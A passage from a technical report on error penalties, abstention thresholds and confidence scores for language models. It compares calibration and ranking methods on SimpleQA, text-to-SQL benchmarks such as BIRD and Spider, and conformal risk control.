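Now let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns, on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so answering pays when:

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
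|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

Rearranging the formula gives the penalty for a chosen threshold, *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

Multiplying every score by 1 − *t* and then adding *t* gives an equivalent form without negative scores, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. An answer now earns *p* on average, so answering is better than abstaining when *p* is greater than *t*. Both forms favour the same decisions, but score differences between systems are larger in the penalty form, ten times larger at *t* = 0.9.

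The threshold rule comes from Chow (1970), and some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues newly propose that mainstream benchmarks state the rule in each prompt.

The threshold is calculated the same way for other payoffs. If a right answer scores *a*, a wrong one loses *w* and an abstention scores *d*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* is above (*w* + *d*)/(*a* + *w*). One scoring rule in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives 4 points for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. Its threshold is 20%, so if one of four options is correct, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right and scores better on average than abstaining.

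The rule depends on the true probability that an answer is right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) explicitly assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated. If a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, then at *L* = 3 it answers because 90% is above the 75% threshold, and it loses an average of 0.2 points per answer.

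Common metrics also imply a penalty, even when nobody has chosen one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that accuracy over all questions scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, which is equivalent to setting *L* = 0. Accuracy minus marginal risk is equivalent to *L* = 1. Marginal risk alone scores an abstention the same as a right answer, so a system can get a perfect score by never answering. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has lower marginal risk, but the second has higher accuracy. With an explicit penalty, the second model scores better until *L* reaches about 8.4.

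### The experiment on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues asked four frontier models the SimpleQA questions with different instructions about abstaining, according to the notes published with their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*. In the open rubrics, they told the model that an abstention would earn *t* and that it should abstain if its probability of being right was below *t*.

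*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 (*L* = 3 and *L* = 9), all four scored below zero, the score a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question. So fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the first threshold were right, and fewer than 90% at the second. For comparison, a model that answered every question with 70% accuracy would score 0.70 − 3 × 0.30, or −0.20, at *L* = 3 and −2.00 at *L* = 9.

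The negative scores also reflect how hard SimpleQA is. On easier questions, a model that answered every question with 95% accuracy would score 0.50 at *L* = 9. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same models would lose points on a company's own questions, but the company can repeat the test on those questions at several penalties.

Scoring by accuracy alone gives a developer no reason to make a model more cautious. Withholding doubtful answers cannot raise the model's accuracy, and lowers it whenever a withheld answer would have been right. With a penalty for errors, withholding these answers raises the score if the share of them that would have been right is below *t*.

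### Whether models respond to the size of the penalty

Stating a penalty in the prompt often has little effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on three test sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right, yet the models almost never abstained. Telling them to base the decision on their own confidence changed almost nothing.

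The models' stated confidence still contained useful information. When the researchers themselves withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below *t*, all ten models they list scored higher. GPT-5-mini's score on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above and divided by 1 + *L*, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten scores remained negative, largely because the models were overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence, for instance, averaged 89% and differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

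A reward for abstaining can have more effect than a penalty for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt with stated payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", which imply a threshold of 0.7. The prompt also asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. They compared it with a plain prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects.

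| Model | Coverage, plain prompt | Selective risk, plain prompt | Coverage, I-CALM | Selective risk, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Selective risk fell for all three models, but they still gave too many doubtful answers. If they had applied the 0.7 threshold to accurate confidence estimates, selective risk would have been below 30%.

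The researchers asked for a best guess after every abstention to find out whether the models had withheld right or wrong answers. GPT-5 mini had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. Ranking answers by the model's stated confidence worked better for GPT-5 mini, with a selective risk of 32.3% at the same coverage, but worse for the other two models. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved a measure of how well abstentions target errors by an average of 28.7%. The measure rose by about 78% for Llama, the weakest model, and 16% for Gemini, but fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini.

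GPT-5 mini was also tested with extreme payoffs, without the five principles. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 lifts the correct threshold from 0.7 to above 0.99, but selective risk stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered selective risk to 28.5%. With that reward the model should never answer, since a right answer earns only 1 point, yet it still gave 68% of the answers it could get right. The payoffs made the model more cautious, but it was not calculating a threshold from them.

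Moon's experiment separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. It gave prompts with Kalai and colleagues' wording to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. At *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase made the models abstain slightly less often.

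A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the stated threshold. Moon proposes a more direct check, asking the same questions at several thresholds. A model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at 0.5 should not answer it at 0.9. With the prompts that lacked the extra line, models made this kind of inconsistent decision on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst model did so on 40%. In another test, the prompt included the probability that the model's own answer was right, so the model only had to compare two numbers, but decisions still barely changed with the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better at this comparison, but when they had to judge their own answers, they too abstained at nearly the same rate at every threshold.

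### Training the model or applying the threshold outside it

These failures could come from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training favours the attempts with the best scores. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that a standard method removes the information about the penalty. The method takes the scores for one question, subtracts their average from each, and divides the results by the spread of the scores. If half of the attempts are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9.

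They left out the division and, as training went on, reduced the rewards at high thresholds so that large penalties would not dominate. After this training, one small model responded to the threshold in its prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is clear progress on earlier attempts, whose results hardly changed with the threshold, but accuracy at the 0.9 threshold was still below the requested 90%.

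Trained behaviour can also be fragile. Moon trained a model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%.

The alternative is to apply a confidence threshold outside the model. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain. Retraining with three different rewards for abstaining changed coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. A model trained only for accuracy, with an outside threshold on its best confidence score, had a selective risk 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL at the same coverage. This advantage is modest, and the model did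 better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The larger advantage is that an operator can change the threshold without retraining the model.

An outside threshold works only if the confidence scores have been calibrated on similar questions. In Moon's experiment with such a threshold, the model answered 46% of questions at *t* = 0.5 (71% of them correctly), 17% at 0.75 (82% correctly) and 4% at 0.9 (89% correctly). Moon had converted the scores to probabilities using labelled answers to the same kinds of question. When the labels came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the test questions came from PopQA, the model gave so many wrong answers at the 0.75 threshold that it scored worse than if it had never answered. A company therefore needs labelled examples from its own work to find the confidence score that corresponds to its threshold.

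### Estimating the cost of an error

For a deployed system, the penalty can reflect the real consequences of answering rather than declining. Suppose a correct database query saves an analyst 20 minutes compared with writing it by hand, and a wrong one leads to three hours of corrections. Then *L* is 180/20, or 9, and the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If the analyst reliably catches mistakes before using the query, and each mistake wastes only five minutes, *L* is 0.25 and the threshold is 20%.

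The penalty also decides whether a particular threshold is worth having. Take again the system that gets 80 of 100 questions right when it answers them all, and 57 of 60 when it withholds the other 40:

| Penalty *L* | Score when it answers all 100 | Score when it answers 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 57 |
| 1 | 60 | 54 |
| 3 | 20 | 48 |
| 9 | −100 | 30 |

Withholding 40 answers removes 17 errors but also 23 right answers, so it raises the score only when the penalty *L* is above 23/17, or about 1.35. An organisation that cannot agree on an exact penalty may still be able to agree on whether it is above or below 1.35.

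Users seldom say how much an error would matter. Someone who asks for last quarter's sales may want a rough idea for a conversation or a figure for a regulatory filing. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They therefore settle for explicit thresholds, even arbitrary ones. A company that knows its users can match the penalty more closely to the harm, as evaluations of clinical systems already do.

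A single penalty is still too crude if some errors within an application do more harm than others. Suppose that half of the questions are low-stakes, with *L* = 1, and half are high-stakes, with *L* = 9. The average penalty of 5 gives a threshold of 0.83. The system would withhold an answer to a low-stakes question if it had a 60% chance of being right, although that answer is worth giving. It would also answer a high-stakes question with an 85% chance of being right, which loses half a point on average. Separate thresholds avoid both mistakes, provided that the system can tell the two kinds of question apart.

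Many answers are neither fully right nor fully wrong. Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", since a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. An organisation can assign points to these outcomes too. If incomplete answers in the Stanford study of legal research tools count as abstentions and *L* = 3, Lexis+ AI scores 29 points over the 202 questions, Ask Practical Law AI −62 and Westlaw's tool −113. Westlaw's tool scores higher than Ask Practical Law AI only when *L* is below about 1.4. A firm that finds incomplete answers useful could give them half a point, which would favour Ask Practical Law AI further.

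Penalties also magnify the grader's mistakes. If the grader marks a right answer as wrong, the score falls by 1 + *L* points, or 10 points when *L* = 9. In Moon's comparison of an outside threshold with the "I abstain" prompt, changing the grades on two or three of the 500 replies would have erased the differences at the two higher thresholds.

Graders can also disagree about what counts as an abstention. In Moon's study, a language model that graded one model's replies by their content counted 20% as abstentions, while a program that looked for an explicit statement in the first sentence counted 1%. A fixed phrase for declining would make abstentions easier to count, but telling a model to use one can itself sharply raise the abstention rate, so the test and the deployed system should use the same wording.

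## Which confidence score to threshold: a comparison on database queries

A threshold based on how bad an error would be needs a confidence score that tracks how likely each answer is to be right. Database queries are convenient for comparing such scores because a program can grade the queries. Some scores come with the answer, while others require several more calls to a model.

### How each score is computed

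Take again the question "How many customers placed an order in 2023?", on the version of the orders table in which Carla ordered twice that year. The right answer is 3, but a query that counts orders returns 4. Suppose a model writes five queries for this question:

| Times written | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023` | 3 |
| 1 | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer) FROM Orders AS o WHERE o.year = 2023` | 3 |
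| 1 | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023)` | 3 |
| 1 | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023` | 4 |

Self-consistency is the share of these samples that agree. Two of the five have identical text, so agreement by text is 40%. Agreement by structure ignores details such as the alias `o`, so it is higher, at 60%. Agreement by execution result is 80%, because four of the queries return 3.

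Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. For SQL, queries that return the same result can count as having the same meaning. With *N* samples, a share *p*ᵢ of which fall in group *i*, the confidence score is:

1 − *H* / log *N*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The score is 1 if all samples agree and 0 if no two do. Here the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.69. Venkat and Anjali (2026) point out in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* that the score would still be 0.69 if the system showed the user the one query that disagreed with the others, though the share of samples agreeing with the displayed answer would fall from 80% to 20%. In their tests this happened so rarely that the score and the share ranked answers almost equally well.

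Log-probabilities can be computed from a single sample. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole query, but programs add their logarithms instead because the product quickly becomes tiny. Suppose the model was almost certain of every token except the one after `COUNT(`, where it gave `DISTINCT` 60% and `*` 40%. If it wrote `DISTINCT`, the whole query has a probability of about 60%.

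Longer queries get lower totals, so researchers often divide the sum by the number of tokens. In a 20-token query, this turns 60% into an average of about 97% per token, and the doubt about `DISTINCT` almost disappears. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) instead scored each query by its most uncertain token, reasoning that a query is only as good as its weakest part. This score requires the probabilities of all the alternatives at each step. OpenAI's interface did not supply these for GPT-4, so the researchers used the average for that model. Anthropic does not provide token probabilities at all. Companies probably set such limits partly for commercial reasons, since detailed probabilities make it easier to train a copy of a model.

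Stated confidence works with any model because the prompt just asks for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. These numbers tend to cluster near 100. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that the median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. For most of these models, a threshold of 50 would withhold almost no answers.

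The last kind of score comes from a judge, a model that receives the question, the schema and the finished query and assesses whether the query is right. The judge can be the model that wrote the query or a different one. If its token probabilities are available, the score is the probability of "YES" as the first word of the reply, divided by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". If these probabilities are 72% and 18%, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 80%. If token probabilities are not available, the judge outputs a number as the score.

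### Measuring ranking and calibration

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks outputs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right queries score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right query has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5.

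Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of outputs in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to 60 queries and gets 45 right (75%). It assigns 60% confidence to another 40 and gets 20 right (50%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.13.

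Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) used standard methods to adjust the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B on questions about tables. ECE fell from 0.315 to below 0.05, but AUROC stayed at 0.518, barely above chance, because the adjustments did not change the order of the answers by confidence.

### Ten scores on 800 BIRD questions

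In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) compared most of these scores on 800 BIRD questions about eight databases. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight queries for each question, and Richardson scored the one it wrote most often. The scored queries had an execution accuracy of 45.1%.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Similarity between the question and the tables and columns used | 0.553 |
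| Agreement by result | 0.613 |
| Agreement by structure | 0.619 |
| Average log-probability | 0.669 |
| Agreement by text | 0.675 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.724 |
| Judge: GPT-4o | 0.770 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.822 |

Whether a query runs is not a useful confidence score, because most wrong queries run too. Log-probability and agreement by text performed equally well within the margin of error. Agreement by text beat agreement by result, which is surprising because agreement by result ignores harmless differences in wording. Richardson does not explain this. One possibility is that queries with different meanings sometimes return the same result by chance, which makes the samples seem to agree more than they do.

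All three judges beat agreement by text, and the kinds of mistake GPT-4o-mini made help to explain why. Its accuracy varied little with the number of tables a query had to join, from 48% with no joins to 45% with three or more, but fell to 28% when the question required arithmetic, such as a ratio or a percentage. A judge can compare the calculation in the query with the one in the question, and GPT-4o's AUROC as a judge was 0.813 on these questions. Its AUROC was only 0.639 when the reference query used `DISTINCT`, the keyword that mattered in the orders example, and agreement did slightly better than the judge when the reference query grouped rows.

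The judge's lead over agreement was larger on the simpler queries, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.638. On these queries, GPT-4o-mini often made the same mistake in every sample, so wrong queries got high agreement scores.

The scores from GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of only 0.43, so the two judges often made different mistakes. Combining their scores raised AUROC by 0.052 over GPT-4o alone and gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.21 for Claude. The drop in ECE overstates the benefit of combining the judges, because Richardson fitted the combination to labelled queries, and fitting a single judge's scores in the same way would also have improved their calibration. More signals don't always help. Adding agreement by text to GPT-4o's judgements, for example, lowered AUROC from 0.770 to 0.754.

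Asking a model to check and revise its own query did not produce a usable confidence score. After one round of self-correction, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, but the model stated at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries. Its average confidence was 97%, about 50 points above its accuracy, which accounts for the ECE of 0.50. The AUROC was 0.637.

### From AUROC to answered questions

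AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong outputs, but a strict threshold depends only on the outputs with the highest scores. Richardson therefore also used half the questions to choose thresholds for three levels of selective risk, and the other half to test them.

| Target for selective risk | Coverage | Selective risk on the test half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
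| 40% | 58% | 38% |

According to the abstract, the result in the middle row comes from the two judges, but the results table labels the score "All signals", so it may also include agreement and log-probability. Agreement by text alone met none of the three targets, because even the queries on which the samples agreed most were wrong too often.

At the 30% target, the system answers 27 of every 100 questions and gets about 20 of them right. It withholds more than half of the 45 correct queries. Its selective risk is 24%, or about three right answers for each wrong one, so it scores better than a system that never answers only if the penalty for an error is less than about 3 times the credit for a correct answer. The threshold for the 20% target raises this limit to about 6 times, but the system then answers only one question in 11. Coverage figures like these come from a test set and are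 not guarantees, which require a separate statistical step.

### Verifiers trained on known databases

A strong judge adds a call to a large model for every query. To see whether a method that needs less compute would do, Richardson trained several small verifiers, which are models or classifiers that learn to score new queries, on 6,400 generated queries labelled right or wrong. To test them on new databases, Richardson trained on seven of the eight databases and tested on the eighth, repeated this with each database left out in turn, and averaged the results.

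| Verifier | AUROC, known databases | AUROC, new databases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using log-probability, agreement and numerical summaries of the text | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| ModernBERT, a small text-reading model | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o as a judge, with no training | – | 0.710 |

On databases from the training set, the verifiers did as well as GPT-4o or Claude used as a judge. On new databases, they did no better than agreement by text had done across the full 800 questions. Neither a larger verifier nor training on a strong judge's explanations fixed this. Adding Spider's 20 databases to the training data raised AUROC on new databases to only 0.682.

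The drop may be smaller than the table suggests. GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.710 when Richardson averages over databases but 0.770 when all the questions are pooled, because pooled AUROC also depends on how well the confidence score separates easy databases from hard ones. The paper does not specify whether the figures for known databases are pooled. If they are, part of the fall to 0.66 comes from the change in averaging.

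Somov and Tutubalina found a similar contrast with a score that needs no judge. They trained T5-3B, an older open model, to write SQL, and withheld any query containing a token that the model had generated with very high uncertainty. On a clinical database included in the training data, this rule caught 92% of the errors, and the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 71.2% to 62.6%. On databases outside the training data, it caught 82% of the errors but withheld so many correct queries that the share fell from 70.9% to 26.5%. Questions that the clinical database could not answer were easier to catch than wrong queries for answerable ones.

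A company with a fixed schema has an advantage in both studies because it can label past queries on its own tables and train a small verifier on them. In Richardson's test on known databases, the simplest classifier answered 21% of questions at a 20% risk target, compared with 9% for GPT-4o as a judge and 1% for agreement. The classifier needs no judge, but it needs token probabilities and several samples per question.

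The verifier keeps its advantage only while the schema stays the same. When the company adds a group of tables or takes over another firm's database, the verifier is being used on what is almost a new database, and a strong judge is the safer choice until there are enough labels for the new tables. The company should also keep all the samples for one question together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the verifier can be tested on questions it was trained on, and its measured AUROC will be too high.

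### Agreement or a judge

Other studies differ from Richardson on which kind of score is best. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) found that agreement among samples was the strongest score that doesn't require access to a model's internal probabilities. They also found that running the queries added useful information.

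Venkat and Anjali tested agreement using a stronger generator, GPT-5.1, which wrote five answers to each question. They were auditing the confidence score of their company's product, a system for querying data in plain language. The score combined agreement with checks on the tables, the joins and the written answer. On BIRD's development questions, it had an AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.721 for agreement by result alone. The main fault was a checklist score that fell to zero whenever the written answer contained an unsupported remark. The product took the lower of the checklist and agreement scores, so an unsupported remark beside a correct figure overrode the evidence from agreement.

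They then wrote a rule in which agreement sets the score and the checks can only lower it. They fixed the rule's code, the thresholds and four hypotheses before generating any answers to Spider questions. On Spider, the new rule had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.566 for the old score, and it withheld 8.8% of right answers, down from 49.0%. Agreement without any of the checks did at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.749. The confirmation is weaker than planned because GPT-5.1 made only 73 errors on Spider, short of the planned minimum of 100.

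After a reviewer asked for it, they also had GPT-5.1 judge its own answers. This part was not in the plan.

| AUROC | BIRD, September run | BIRD, October run | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by result | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.749 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 0.715 | 0.689 | 0.805 |
| Average of the two | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.837 |

The judge did not clearly beat agreement on any of the three sets, but the average of the two scores beat agreement on all of them. This advantage depends on the grader, which here was another OpenAI model. When Venkat and Anjali instead required an exact match with the reference result, the judge ranked below agreement on every set and averaging helped much less.

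A second company's model was a more dependable addition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each Spider question once. When its result differed from GPT-5.1's, GPT-5.1 was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 92.6% overall. Using this difference to break ties in agreement raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800, and some of the gain remained under exact matching. Together with the results from Richardson's pair of judges, this is good evidence that models from different providers catch different errors. However, sampling five answers costs about five times as much as sampling one.

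Voss found almost the reverse of Richardson's ordering. On TableBench, a set of 836 difficult questions about tables, scores based on a model's evaluation of its own answer had AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.77, while scores based on agreement between answers had AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.86. Instead of repeated sampling, one agreement score used the same table in four formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV) and measured how often the answers matched.

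The form of the output may explain the conflict. An SQL query contains the steps that produce its result, so a judge can check each one. The answer to a question about a table is often only a number or a name, which leaves a judge much less to check. Whether a model judges its own answers does not explain the conflict, because GPT-4o-mini beat agreement in Richardson's study even when it judged its own queries.

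Self-checking can also work well on one test and much less well on another with the same model. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked small open models whether their own multiple-choice answers were right. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the self-check had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the average log-probability. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.667 and 0.593. A model that has learned a common misconception may well judge it correct when asked to check, though Phalod offers this kind of explanation only as an interpretation.

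The choice of baseline matters too. When Phalod summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, the same model reached 0.753 on ARC-Challenge and 0.742 on TruthfulQA without a second call. On TruthfulQA, the summed score was better than the score that required a second call.

Neither agreement nor a judge can supply knowledge that is missing from the database. In an illustrative case from Venkat and Anjali, someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. Counting the rows whose location column names the state gives 2, but the true answer is 213. Staff stopped filling in that column years ago, and the state now appears in the first part of each site's identifier. Every sample could make this mistake, and a judge that sees only the schema would have no basis for marking the query wrong.

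### Confidence that points the wrong way

If wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones, AUROC is below 0.5 and a stricter threshold makes the remaining answers less accurate. This happened in Voss's study when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether its own answer was correct. AUROC was 0.423, and the margin of error excluded 0.5. When the same model stated its confidence along with its answers, AUROC was 0.756, so the problem lay in how the model was asked. In Phalod's study, the self-check of TinyLlama, a very small model, had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA. An operator could reverse such a score, turning 0.423 into 0.577, but an inversion that depends on the prompt may vanish when the wording changes.

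The most dramatic report of inverted confidence was a mistake. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% on all questions to 98.7% on the 30% with the highest confidence. The paper reported that DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3% to 55.1%, which would make its confidence worse than useless for deciding which questions to answer.

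Cacioli withdrew the DeepSeek-R1 finding in November. The model had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions. The test software recorded each refusal as an answer that the model had kept and bet on, and the grader then marked it wrong, which accounted for 71 of the model's 77 apparent errors. Across all 20 models, 83 of the 168 free-text answers that the grader marked wrong were right.

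The corrected analysis leaves those questions out. On the remaining 452, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rises from 92.9% to 96.9% at 50% coverage, and DeepSeek-R1's stays near 98% at every coverage level. DeepSeek-R1's decisions to keep or withdraw an answer are still a poor filter, but now because it withdrew 95% of its right answers. It bet on five of its six wrong answers and 39% of its right ones, but six errors are too few to establish that it bets more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

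*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) had a similar fault. In its first version, the stated confidence of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530 on MMLU. The program that read the replies had failed to find a number in 980 of 1,500 cases and had filled in 50 each time. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC is 0.800, though these may not be typical of the rest.

An operator can catch both kinds of fault by keeping the raw replies and counting refusals and missing scores separately. A table of right and wrong answers by high and low confidence then shows what kind of problem remains. If nearly all the errors have high confidence, the threshold lets them through. If most of the right answers have low confidence, the threshold discards them. By Cacioli's criterion, establishing the first pattern takes at least 35 errors, even if the model is highly confident in all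 of them.

The operator should run this check with the deployed system's prompt and the kind of question it will receive. DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence on MMLU had a respectable AUROC of 0.769. Across the 20 models given both tests, the quality of the keep-or-withdraw decisions did not predict the quality of stated confidence. The subject also matters. Cacioli found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on professional subjects such as law and accounting, with an average AUROC of 0.750, and worst on formal reasoning, with 0.655.

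### Weak generators and stronger ones

Most of these results come from models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini got 45% of Richardson's BIRD questions right, and GPT-4.1-mini got 52%. Dave and colleagues report that the best published system scores above 81% on BIRD's test questions. None of Voss's models exceeded 43% on TableBench. Phalod's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Somov and Tutubalina used T5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. GPT-5.1 is the strongest generator in the group, but OpenAI has since released better models.

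Some of the apparent weakness comes from the benchmark. GPT-5.1's answers matched BIRD's reference results on only 54% of the questions, but Venkat and Anjali's grading model accepted 73% of the answers in one run and 83% in another.

The coverage figures are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on the generator's accuracy as well as on the score. Suppose a threshold keeps 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70 for a score with only two levels:

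| Accuracy before the threshold | Right answers kept, per 100 questions | Wrong answers kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 31.5 | 16.5 | 34% |
| 90% | 63 | 3 | 4.5% |

When confidence scores rank answers equally well for both, a strong generator can be quite safe while a weak one remains unusable. However, the strong generator's threshold withholds 27 right answers to remove 7 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 4 times the value of a right answer.

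A judge's advantage may shrink if the generator improves and the judge does not. When GPT-4o-mini judged queries written by the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.677. Richardson concludes that the judge should be at least as strong as the generator. A company that already uses the best model available will find that hard to achieve, which is another reason to try a judge from a different provider.

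The errors that a better generator still makes may also be harder to detect. Cacioli took questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence and tested its successor on them. Google's Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors, but was almost as confident as its predecessor in the ones it still got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's, but was about 8 points less confident in the rest. AUROC rose by 0.21 for Gemma and only 0.09 for Opus, even though Opus's confidence in its remaining errors fell more.

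Finally, evaluating any score requires more labeling when the generator is strong, because AUROC depends on having enough wrong answers to compare with the right ones. At GPT-5.1's accuracy on Spider, a company would need to label about 1,350 answers to find 100 errors.

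## Guaranteed error rates: conformal abstention tested on Spider-Realistic

A threshold that kept errors to 10% on past questions may allow more on new ones, because its success was partly luck. Conformal risk control chooses the threshold so that the expected error rate on new questions stays below a set limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that the method works with any model and any confidence score. Liu and colleagues tested it in September 2026 on Spider-Realistic, the 508-question set where their experts found fault with about one in six of the answers that the test suites accepted.

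### Choosing the threshold

For a system that either answers or declines, the method has four steps:

1. The team collects *n* questions of the kind the system will receive, which form the calibration set. It runs the system on them, records the confidence scores, and has a grader mark each answer right or wrong.
2. At any candidate threshold, a question has a loss of 1 if the system would answer it wrongly, and 0 if the system would answer correctly or decline.
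3. The team adds up the losses to get *W*, the number of wrong answers at that threshold.
4. It picks the loosest threshold for which (*W* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most the target. If no threshold qualifies, the system declines every question.

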